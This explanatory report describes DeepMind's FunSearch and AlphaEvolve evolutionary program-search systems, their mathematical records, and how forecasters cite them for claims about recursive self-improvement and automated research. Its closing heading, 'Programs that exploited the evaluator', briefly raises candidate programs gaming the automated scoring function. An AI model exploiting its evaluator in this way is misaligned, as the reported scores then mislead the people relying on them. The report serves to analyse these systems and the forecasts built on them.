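# FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as evidence in forecasts of AI-automated research

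## What did FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are two Google DeepMind systems that search for new mathematical objects and better algorithms. FunSearch appeared in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Both use evolutionary program search, in which a language model proposes changes to a computer program, a second program (the evaluator) scores the result without human judgement, and the best programs become the basis for new proposals. The two systems set records on problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Google also used AlphaEvolve's output in its data centres, its chips and the training of its Gemini models.

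Forecasters have used these results to argue that AI can do original research, that it already speeds up its own development, and that fully automated research is near. AI research automation is the use of AI to do the work of improving AI, from helping with single tasks to carrying out the whole process. Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. If an AI system finds a one-off way to cut the cost of training a model, that is research automation, and it becomes recursive self-improvement only if the resulting model is better at finding the next cut. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing all of AI research.

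### One turn of the loop

The main mathematical test of FunSearch was the cap set problem. The problem treats each list of *n* numbers, where every number is 0, 1 or 2, as a point in *n* dimensions. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three lie on a line. (In arithmetic terms, no three of them add up to zero in every position, where 3 and 6 also count as zero.) The task is to find the largest cap set. In two dimensions, the largest contains four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions, and in eight dimensions there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to try.

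Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They wrote a short program, the skeleton, to build cap sets instead of asking a language model for a cap set directly. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not break the cap-set rule. The search changes the priority function, a few lines of code that initially assign the same number to every point.

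One turn then goes as follows.

1. The system samples two earlier versions of the priority function from a database, with a preference for high scores and short code.
2. It builds a prompt from them. The lower-scoring version comes first under the name `priority_v0`, the better one follows as `priority_v1`, and the prompt ends with the bare header of a function named `priority_v2`.
3. The language model writes the body of `priority_v2`.
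4. The evaluator runs the new function inside the skeleton. It discards any function that overruns its time or memory or gives an invalid output, and otherwise returns the size of the cap set.
5. The database stores the function with its score, and the next turn begins.

FunSearch keeps its programs on separate "islands" that evolve independently, because a search that always built on its current best program would soon produce only variations on it. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs by their scores and picks a group with score *s* with probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*). *T* shrinks as programs accumulate, so the selection increasingly favours the highest-scoring groups.

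FunSearch's base model, the general language model that proposes the changes, was Codey, a Google model for writing code. It had no special training on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it made little use of the problem's context and describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They drew about a million samples from it to get their results.

### The evaluator

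AlphaEvolve runs the same loop, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the system, fit it into six lines of code. They write the evaluator as a function *h* that takes a candidate solution *x* and returns one or more scores:

*h*(*x*) = (*h*₁(*x*), …, *h*ₖ(*x*)), where higher is better.

For a mathematical problem, *h* is usually very simple. Suppose the goal is to find the largest possible graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) in which no five points are all joined to one another or all unjoined. The evaluator runs the candidate program, which outputs a graph, and checks whether the graph has this property. If it does, the score is the number of points. This procedure doesn't require understanding why the graph works or how to find a bigger one.

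Other evaluators use more computation. Some train and test a whole machine-learning model for every candidate, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours scoring one. To save computation, AlphaEvolve can run candidates through increasingly difficult tests and drop the weak ones early.

Language models often produce plausible code or mathematics that is wrong. Here such errors mostly just waste computing time, because a wrong candidate fails the check or scores badly. This protection depends on how good *h* is, and a person has to decide what *h* measures.

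### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems along these lines:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Samples from the base model | Millions | Thousands |
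| Base model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Frontier models, with a benefit from stronger ones |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs plus background and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

For forecasters, the most interesting difference is probably how much each system depends on its base model. FunSearch worked about as well with one code model as with another, so it isn't clear that better language models would have improved it. AlphaEvolve did better with stronger base models in DeepMind's ablation experiments (runs with one component removed or weakened), which suggests that it would improve as language models do. The 2025 version combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and supplied many ideas, with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower and occasionally supplied better ones.

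AlphaEvolve users still provide the evaluator and an initial program, and they mark the parts of the program that the system may change. The initial program can be crude. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, also lists a plain-language description of the problem as a user input.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve more kinds of program. FunSearch evolved programs that construct an object from scratch, while for many of its mathematical problems AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for the object. Each new program received the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The final record often came from a series of quite different search programs. Early ones made large gains from a random start, and later ones refined a nearly optimal solution.

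### The results in mathematics

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. Every run beat the old record on a related question, which is how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. Mathematicians measure this growth by a number *C*, the highest value that the *n*-th root of the largest size can approach as the dimension *n* increases. FunSearch, with some help from researchers who read its programs, raised the proven minimum for *C* from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, but note that it is still far from the proven maximum of 2.756.

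In each case the output was a program short enough for a person to read, so the researchers could work out by hand how the set of 512 was built. In DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) called these the first discoveries anyone had made on open mathematical problems with a language model.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers with four rows and four columns) using 48 multiplications and complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the schoolbook eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

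The count leaves out additions and multiplications by fixed constants. The count matters because the same method works on matrices whose entries are themselves matrices, so the saving compounds. For large *n*×*n* matrices, Strassen's method needs about *n*^2.807 multiplications and the new one needs about *n*^2.792. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that earlier methods also used fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods don't work recursively on larger matrices. The 56-year-old record that the new method broke was for methods that do work recursively.

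AlphaEvolve found the 48 steps by improving a program that searched for them. It started from a standard numerical optimisation program and changed its components over 15 successive rewrites. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it by the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each answer to whole or half values so that the methods would be exact. The same approach improved the record for 14 combinations of matrix sizes.

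A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version of the result without complex numbers. In August 2026, 48 was still the best known figure on *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, a problem page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI lists finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem, although it thinks 48 is unlikely to be the true minimum. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

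The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, just as six pennies fit snugly around a seventh (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In three dimensions it is 12, and mathematicians know the exact number in only a few higher dimensions. In other dimensions they have lower bounds from actual arrangements and upper bounds from proofs.

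Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University, had set the lower bound on the kissing number in eleven dimensions at 592, according to *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. AlphaEvolve raised it to 593. To check an arrangement, an evaluator can represent each outer sphere by a vector of length one in the direction of its centre. Two spheres avoid overlapping if and only if the inner product of their vectors is at most 1/2, which means the angle between them is at least 60 degrees. A computer can easily check all 175,528 pairs among 593 spheres, but no one had previously found such an arrangement.

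The arrangement of 593 spheres improved the record by only one, and much larger gains were possible. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of AI agents that could see and build on one another's attempts later raised the eleven-dimensional record to 604.

In a broader test, Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, starting each time from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases, found a better one in about 20%, and fell short in the remaining 5% or so. Many of the constructions it matched are probably already optimal, so it could not have improved on them.

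The 20% covers a set of problems that DeepMind curated, on which a single better construction counts as progress, so it does not measure the success rate on open mathematics as a whole. The gains vary a lot in size. In a problem about packing a given number of smaller hexagons into a larger one, AlphaEvolve reduced the larger hexagon's side from 4.000 to 3.942. On the minimum overlap problem, a question about sets of whole numbers that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, it lowered the upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Both results are correct and set new records, but mathematicians had already decided that these numbers were worth improving.

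### Where the method stops

Novikov and colleagues write in DeepMind's white paper that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that "it handles problems for which it is possible to devise an automated evaluator". Many problems in mathematics and computing qualify. In the natural sciences, researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments, and Novikov and colleagues treat work that needs manual experiments as out of scope. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as a program's simplicity, but its designers did not optimise it for this.

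A system with this restriction is evaluator-bound, meaning it can work only on problems for which someone can write an evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch works best when the score is graded, so that a slightly better attempt earns a slightly higher number, and when a person can isolate the part of the program that needs improving. They gave theorem proving as an example of a task outside its reach, because although a computer can check whether a finished proof is valid, it is unclear how to score a failed proof for being close.

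In open-ended research, choosing the question and judging the answer are part of the work, and there is no fixed score. Much of mathematics is like this, including the mathematics surrounding the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records. Yang and colleagues observe that a computer search begins from a given way of representing the problem, such as a list of coordinates and a quantity to maximise. A mathematician may need to abandon that representation when it becomes limiting, pose new intermediate problems, and connect structures that looked unrelated. The evaluator *h* could confirm that AlphaEvolve's 593 points prove that 593 spheres fit around a central sphere in eleven dimensions. It does not score explanations of why that arrangement exists or whether the idea behind it carries over to other dimensions.

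## Who has cited these results in forecasts, and to show what?

People cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve in support of three different claims:

- Existence: language models can make new discoveries.
- Speed-up: AI already speeds up its own development.
- Extrapolation: automated research is therefore near.

One confirmed discovery is enough to show that AI can make discoveries. Showing that AI speeds up research requires a comparison with the time or money the same work would have taken without it. Extrapolating from these results to the rest of research is a forecast, so it also requires some reason to think that a method that worked on these problems will work on others.

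The existence claim and the speed-up claim can each be true without the other. A record cap set doesn't make the next language model cheaper to train. Before AlphaEvolve, engineers used automatic search to tune the code that runs on AI chips, and this tuning can make training faster without producing any discovery of scientific interest. The extrapolation claim can also be true for reasons unrelated to either system. Speakers often shift from one claim to another, so it matters which one a given citation supports.

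### Can a language model discover anything?

When FunSearch came out in December 2023, DeepMind used it to counter the criticism that language models only repeat what people have written or make things up. "It's not in the training data—it wasn't even known," Pushmeet Kohli, then a vice president of research at DeepMind, told *Technology Review*. He told *Nature* that nobody had previously shown a system based on a language model going beyond what mathematicians and computer scientists knew. His argument rested entirely on FunSearch, which is reasonable because one good example is enough to show that something is possible.

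The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) collected remarks about FunSearch in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. Erik Brynjolfsson, a professor at Stanford, wrote that the FunSearch result was "undoubtedly just the beginning of a new age of scientific discovery". In DeepMind's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes expected that using language models to write algorithms would become common practice for many problems in science and industry, and predicted that FunSearch would improve "as a natural consequence of the wider progress of LLMs".

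These are extrapolations about science and industry in general, and none gives a date for automated AI research. The prediction about FunSearch was odd, because FunSearch gained nothing from a larger language model, and it fits AlphaEvolve much better. Davis thought the excitement was unwarranted, partly because FunSearch did not give its language model a description of the problem.

Even after FunSearch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel kept asking why models that have memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Tyler Cowen posted the question on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in February 2025 (*Dwarkesh’s Question*). Cowen recalled his 2023 quip, "I think they have,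 we just haven't asked them," but now found that less clear. He also passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

FunSearch doesn't come up in Cowen's post, although the system was 14 months old by then. This may be because Patel had asked about connections between known facts, of the kind a well-read doctor might make. FunSearch's 512-point cap set is new knowledge, but it isn't a connection of that kind.

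By April 2025 Patel had made a broader claim, that the models "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes the remark. FunSearch is a better answer to this claim than to his earlier one. Anyone who credits the whole system could count its 2023 cap set result as a discovery, though someone who credits only what the language model did alone might still agree with Patel.

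The same disagreement had already come up on the forum LessWrong in February 2025. Cole Wyeth had written that language models "have never done anything important" and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He called this a crux, meaning that a counterexample would change his mind about where the technology was going. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked readers for counterexamples and noted that the answer mattered for timelines.

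Demski thought it plausible that language models could have such insights. He cited an experiment as evidence that they combine scattered information. Researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, and the model could then state that the city was Paris. But Demski acknowledged that people already knew where Paris was. His example from real research was a rumour that a language model had given a chemist a working fix for a failed synthesis, and that the chemist could not find the idea anywhere else.

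FunSearch had the advantage that anyone could check its result. One participant offered the 512-point cap set as a possible counterexample. He conceded that the problem wasn't hugely important, but mathematicians had already cared about it, and people who tried other language models and set-ups had found 512 hard to reproduce.

One person replied that FunSearch was "a very non-central example" of a language model proving something, because the model had served as a generator of programs inside a larger system, and DeepMind couldn't simply keep running that system to get more theorems. They also said that DeepMind had tuned the model for mathematics, but FunSearch's base model was a general code model with no special training on the problem. They added that nothing seemed to have come of the work since, but Novikov and colleagues list several later uses of FunSearch, including models of human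 and animal behaviour and competitive programming. AlphaEvolve appeared less than three months after the exchange.

Wyeth's standard was "conceptual knowledge production", though he would also have counted a proof of any open conjecture, as long as the conjecture hadn't been made up for the purpose. People in the thread disagreed about whether finding the cap set counted as an insight, and whether the insight belonged to the language model. Nobody disputed that the cap set was new.

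Another participant argued that drawing that line too strictly could mislead forecasters. Human mathematicians also do something like evolutionary search. They think of five half-baked generalisations, reject four, and find something useful while failing at the fifth. If people give humans all the credit until a model can do every step alone, that model will look like a sudden jump, even if models had been taking over the steps one at a time. This argument supports tracking partial contributions, and it would apply to FunSearch even if Wyeth was right that the cap set result fell short of an insight.

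AlphaEvolve made it easier to argue that LLMs can make new discoveries. Mario Krenn, who leads a research group on artificial scientists at a Max Planck institute, called it "the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose LLMs" in *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, a May 2025 Scientific American article. DeepMind dates its own first discovery with an LLM to FunSearch in 2023. The two statements are compatible because FunSearch's base model specialised in code and AlphaEvolve's did not.

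Two other researchers in the article were more cautious. Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at Oxford, expected the tool to help only with the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can present as problems for code to solve. Huan Sun of Ohio State University wanted a wider group of researchers to test it before she believed the reported results, because only DeepMind could run it at the time.

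### Does AI already speed up its own development?

The speed-up claim began with AlphaEvolve, because DeepMind had used the system on Google's own computers for about a year before announcing it. Novikov and colleagues write in the white paper's abstract that AlphaEvolve "accelerated the training of the LLM underpinning AlphaEvolve itself".

That sentence is based on one kernel, a small, heavily used program that carries out one basic computation on an AI chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues describe this as a novel instance of Gemini optimising its own training, and most later descriptions of AlphaEvolve as self-improving AI trace back to it.

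In DeepMind's announcement, Novikov and colleagues went further and wrote that AlphaEvolve "is accelerating AI performance and research velocity". Their evidence for research velocity was the time that engineers save. According to the announcement, optimising a kernel used to take weeks of expert effort and now takes days of automated experiments. The white paper gives the earlier figure as "several months". Either would be a large saving on that task, but neither document reports how much Google's AI research sped up as a whole.

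"Currently, the gains are moderate," Novikov and colleagues write in the AlphaEvolve white paper, and an improvement takes months to feed into the next version of the system. They expect people to see more value in setting up problems with good evaluators, and more useful discoveries to follow. They also propose distillation, or training the next base model to do on its own some of what AlphaEvolve now achieves through a long search. They think this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. They give no dates and don't predict that AI will take over research as a whole.

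DeepMind used bolder language in its May 2026 review of AlphaEvolve's first year, in which Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". His evidence was a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed and Google built into the new chips. This speed-up claim rests wholly on AlphaEvolve, but Dean gives no figure for how much better the chips will be or how much sooner they will arrive.

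The review ends by predicting that the next breakthroughs will come from algorithms that can "learn, evolve and optimize themselves". Kohli likewise wrote, in his own 2026 post, of bringing "the power of self-improving algorithms" to more problems. This wording blurs the difference between a system that improves other programs and one that improves itself. In most of the review's applications, such as DNA sequencing, delivery routes and power grids, AlphaEvolve improved programs that did not in turn improve AlphaEvolve. Even the largest gains in training speed that the review reports were for other companies' models. Training speed doubled for a large model at the payments company Klarna and rose roughly fourfold for molecular-simulation models at the software company Schrödinger. Only the work on Google's own chips, kernels and data centres could feed back into AlphaEvolve.

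### Is automated research near?

Two days after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Alberto Romero (2025), who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, said in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself* that the system "marks the dawn of recursive AI". He considered recursive self-improvement and the return of evolutionary methods the two most important things about it. But he called the measured gains only "ok" and thought them too small so far to matter for his analysis.

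Romero's argument depends mostly on a pattern in DeepMind's work over a decade, from the game-playing AlphaGo through the protein-structure model AlphaFold to AlphaEvolve. He sees each system as a step towards science that runs without people. His argument would presumably be much the same if the saving in training time had been only 0.1%. He also describes the process as automated from start to finish, although a person chooses the problem and writes the evaluator.

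AI Explained's *AI Improves at Self-improving*, a podcast episode from the same week, has an equally confident title but a more careful argument. The presenter called AlphaEvolve "the final proof" for doubters that language models "are not a dead end". This goes further than citing AlphaEvolve as an existence proof, because it is a claim about the technology's future, and it rests almost entirely on AlphaEvolve. He also described several feedback loops. For example, a cheaper Gemini could help produce a better AlphaEvolve, and programs that AlphaEvolve had found could serve as training data for the next Gemini. He suspected that DeepMind had already trained Gemini 2.5 on such programs, but offered no direct evidence.

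*AI Improves at Self-improving* says that AlphaEvolve "isn't quite confirmation of an imminent fast takeoff" (a very rapid rise in AI capability), because it needs an automated evaluator. The article adds that laboratory experiments take time however clever the scientist is, and that AlphaEvolve could improve parts of itself but could not have created itself from scratch.

The episode also quotes Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, who found AlphaEvolve "deeply disturbing for reinforcement learning diehards like yours truly". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and OpenAI had invested heavily in it. AlphaEvolve got its results by using models to search, without retraining them. Wei wondered whether a well-prepared model plus good search might be all that AI needs for scientific innovation. If so, the route to automated science could be shorter than he had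 assumed, but he qualified the idea with "maybe" and gave no date.

Wyeth responded to AlphaEvolve in the same month, and his response is the clearest case of someone changing a forecast because of it. Three months earlier, he had written that language models had produced no insights at all. Now he wrote that Gemini seemed to be improving itself in a meaningful sense, and that he had not expected this much progress so soon. He was much less certain about the limits of language models and less willing to dismiss very short timelines.

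Wyeth made the change because one of his predictions had failed. When he had asked why language models produced no new insights, people often told him that nobody was letting them run for long enough. He assumed that DeepMind was already trying this and that it wasn't working. AlphaEvolve showed that DeepMind was trying it and that it was working, at least to some extent.

Wyeth also noticed that the year of secrecy had conflicting implications for timelines. If Google had been using AlphaEvolve for many months, some form of self-improvement was no longer new inside the company, and its best systems were probably further along, which would be a reason for shorter timelines. But the gains from AlphaEvolve would then already be part of the recent rate of progress. A forecaster who extends that trend has already counted them, and shouldn't raise the projected rate after learning where some of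 the progress came from.

Wyeth had reservations about the kind of problem involved. Arranging spheres and multiplying small matrices looked to him a bit like exhaustive search, and he didn't know how much the language model had contributed beyond a large amount of computation. He said he lacked the expertise to judge whether a vigorous search without AI would have done as well. The system also seemed to specialise in problems whose answers are easy to verify, and some other doubters think success on such problems is almost no evidence about the rest of research. Wyeth ended up mostly convinced, but he gave no probability or year, so it's hard to tell how far his forecast moved.

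One reader replied that tests had already shown that AI models were good at optimising kernels, and that DeepMind itself described the rate of improvement as moderate. In this reader's view, much of what was new was that Google had combined known abilities in a single system with a better base model.

Kohli went further than the white paper in a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked whether AlphaEvolve was the watershed when AI becomes able to make new scientific discoveries, and he called it "a key sort of milestone". When she asked whether a fast takeoff in scientific discovery was coming, he answered, "I think we are living through the middle of it."

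This is among the strongest statements anyone at DeepMind has made in connection with these results, but AlphaEvolve is only part of the support for it. Kohli's main example of science speeding up was AlphaFold, which predicts in a second a protein structure that might once have taken years and a million dollars to work out. He was also talking about science in general, not about AI doing AI research. He also set a condition, saying that AlphaEvolve works wherever people have an evaluator they really trust. He named two bottlenecks, validating results in the real world and making the technology accessible, and mentioned the difficulty of capturing what matters in a problem. By June 2025 it had become standard to ask whether self-improving AI had arrived, and an episode of the podcast No Priors with Kohli and his colleague Matej Balog had a chapter titled "Are We At Self-Improving AI?"

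Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was more cautious in July 2025. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), Fridman suggested that AlphaEvolve enables "something like recursive self-improvement potentially". Hassabis agreed that such a system might eventually run from end to end, though he wasn't sure that anyone should want it to. He said that people still made various decisions in the process and that the systems of the time needed very specific instructions. They could make matrix multiplication faster, but an instruction such as "just make a better version of yourself" was too unconstrained for them.

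Hassabis described AlphaEvolve's gains as incremental. As an example of what was missing, he gave the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models depend, and doubted that a system like AlphaEvolve could have invented it. He thought no system had yet unequivocally made a leap of that size, and that simple search on top of a model would probably not be enough. He considered choosing the right question the hardest part of science, harder than solving a problem already posed.

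In the same interview, Hassabis put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030 at about 50%, meaning a system that can match all the cognitive functions of the human brain, which would presumably include doing AI research. He thought it about equally likely that scaling up existing methods would be enough or that the field would need new ideas, and his company, DeepMind, was spending about half its resources on each. He did not offer AlphaEvolve as a reason for his 2030 estimate, and when he did discuss the system, he mostly used it to illustrate what AI could not yet do.

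METR returned to AlphaEvolve's numbers in August 2026 while looking for signs that AI had increased the overall rate of discovery. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a likely one in mathematics. It found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the kind of work closest to AlphaEvolve's, across seven long-running public records, including the speed of training a small language model and the strength of a chess program.

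METR cites the 23% and 1% figures in a footnote as one example of AI companies announcing efficiencies found by their own tools. METR treats these announcements as part of a puzzle, because if AI is finding so many improvements, the public records should be improving faster than before. One of the seven records is the exponent for multiplying very large matrices. AlphaEvolve's 48-step method gives an exponent of about 2.792, while the best proven exponent is 2.371339, and people made all the progress towards that figure. METR warns that AI agents collected and analysed the data and that mistakes probably remain.

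METR also quotes DeepMind as saying that AlphaEvolve can take on many problems at a time without much expert supervision for each, but cautions that human expertise can still go unnoticed in choosing problems, training the model and checking solutions. METR thinks that learning why AI speeds up some fields more than others could reveal a lot about how close recursive self-improvement is, but it gives no timeline. One of its possible explanations is that AI companies are finding efficiencies at a growing rate and keeping them private, as Google did with AlphaEvolve for a year.

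## Which parts of the research did the system do?

METR's caution that human expertise can go unnoticed suggests testing the existence claim by asking, for each step of a research project, whether people or the system did it. The answers don't change whether the 512-point cap set is new, but they do affect what a forecaster can extrapolate, because a system could become far better at one step and still leave the others to people.

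A diagram in the white paper by Novikov and colleagues shows the human defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve figuring out "How?" Later work shows in more detail who did what. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, some open and some solved. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, reported failures as well as successes. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) describe using AlphaEvolve to prove theorems in computer science. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* covers 11 outside mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months.

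| Step | Who did it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | An AI literature search suggested at least one |
| Stating it precisely | People | By 2026, an AI assistant wrote first drafts |
| Writing the evaluator | People | The same assistant drafted these too |
| Proposing ideas | AlphaEvolve | Hints from experts often decided how far it got |
| Testing the ideas | AlphaEvolve | People had to find and fix flaws in the evaluators |
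| Interpreting the result | Mostly people | Another AI system explained some constructions |
| Proving a general theorem | People | Other AI systems proved some results |
| Judging its importance | People | None |

### A Kakeya set from start to finish

One of the 67 problems went through nearly all of these steps. It is set in a three-dimensional space where each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1, for a prime number *p*, and arithmetic wraps around so that *p* counts as 0. The space has *p*³ points, and each line has *p* points. A Kakeya set contains at least one whole line in every direction, and the problem is to find how small such a set can be.

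Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, so they asked AlphaEvolve for a program to build a Kakeya set for any prime *p*. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets, after adjusting for the size of the space. When the mathematicians showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions, they included only small cases, because they had found that it produced more general rules with less data.

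AlphaEvolve found several new constructions in three dimensions. One works for every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It shows that the smallest Kakeya set has at most ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points. For *p* = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the space. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms plus an error term that could grow in proportion to *p*, so the new construction improves only the last term.

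The mathematicians now had a program that did well on the primes they had tried, but no proof that it would do so on all the others. They gave the program to Deep Think, a Gemini system for mathematical reasoning, which derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof. The mathematicians compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. Then AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

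The systems could not complete this sequence in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which made it too hard for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate formula, so the mathematicians couldn't compare it with the computed sizes and had to check the proof by hand. They also checked the five-dimensional proof by hand. In both cases the two leading terms again matched earlier work, and any gains were in smaller terms that the earlier work had not focused on.

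The mathematicians also noticed that the four-dimensional set matched one from an earlier paper, up to a change of variables, except inside a three-dimensional part of the space. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, though its base model may have learned the idea in training.

People did more of the work on a closely related problem, which concerns Nikodym sets. A set is Nikodym if every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and got a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and any previously known. Tao wrote a separate paper about the new construction.

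The three-dimensional Kakeya result is stronger evidence for the existence claim than a record alone, because AI systems proposed the construction, tested it and proved that it works. People chose the problem, designed the scoring, passed the results from one system to the next and decided which results deserved a formal proof.

### Who supplied the ideas?

Most of the white paper's discoveries on open problems began with suggestions from Javier Gómez-Serrano and Tao, who also advised Novikov and colleagues on how to formulate the problems. In the 67-problem study, one problem, about difference bases, came from a literature-search tool built on Gemini 2.5. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most, but what people put into the prompt greatly affected the result.

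A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The aim is to cover a large *n* with a small set, usually measured by the square of the set's size, divided by *n*, where lower is better. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this until Georgiev and colleagues gave it correct code for Singer difference sets, a known family of constructions. It then reached 2.6390.

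Another problem is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every step size *d*, the running total of every *d*-th term stays between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before its progress slowed. With advice in the prompt to try sequences with a multiplicative pattern, it reached 380 in the same time.

In one experiment, the hint gave a known result but no method. The task was to find small Nikodym sets in a plane of *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only about *q* log *q* points. The mathematicians then told it that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, which is many more when *q* is large. It immediately began to find sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result. This kind of hint isn't available on an open problem,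 because nobody knows whether a better answer exists.

Other kinds of advice did help on open problems. Researchers looking for the largest set of points on a 64×64 grid in which no three form an isosceles triangle had found a set of 110. They suspected that 112 was possible, but had not found such a set after many months. Georgiev and colleagues studied the earlier sets and advised AlphaEvolve that the best ones were probably almost symmetric, with most points near the edge. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 in a few days.

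According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. They don't report a controlled comparison, but these cases fit the claim. They also say that AlphaEvolve kept to the gist of the advice it was given while getting as much out of it as it could, which suggests that the advice often determined the general approach.

But people didn't supply every idea. Without any hints, AlphaEvolve improved a bound that compares how many different sums and differences a set of whole numbers can have, from 1.0598 to 1.1219. In another case, the mathematicians asked it to confirm what they thought was the full range of values for which a certain inequality about polynomials holds. Its results indicated that the range was slightly larger. When they looked at the polynomials it had used, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of requiring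 the roots to add up to zero. They then conjectured two new inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both.

AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, a well-known open question about graphs, but there may be none. Its failure on a second question about sums and differences is more informative. It reached only about 1.21 in a few hours without hints, although mathematicians already had a construction that gives 1.2715. That construction is a simple shape in a high-dimensional space.

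On several classical inequalities that had already been solved, AlphaEvolve guessed the best function within one or two steps. Georgiev and colleagues think the base model recognised the scoring formula and recalled the answer. Such recall is useful in a research tool, but it is weak evidence that the system can discover things.

Overall, they judge that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new and deep insight. They had used the system on dozens of problems, and their view is close to Wyeth's distinction between producing results and producing concepts.

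### Programs that exploited the evaluator

Testing looks like the most automatic step, but people also had to test the evaluator.

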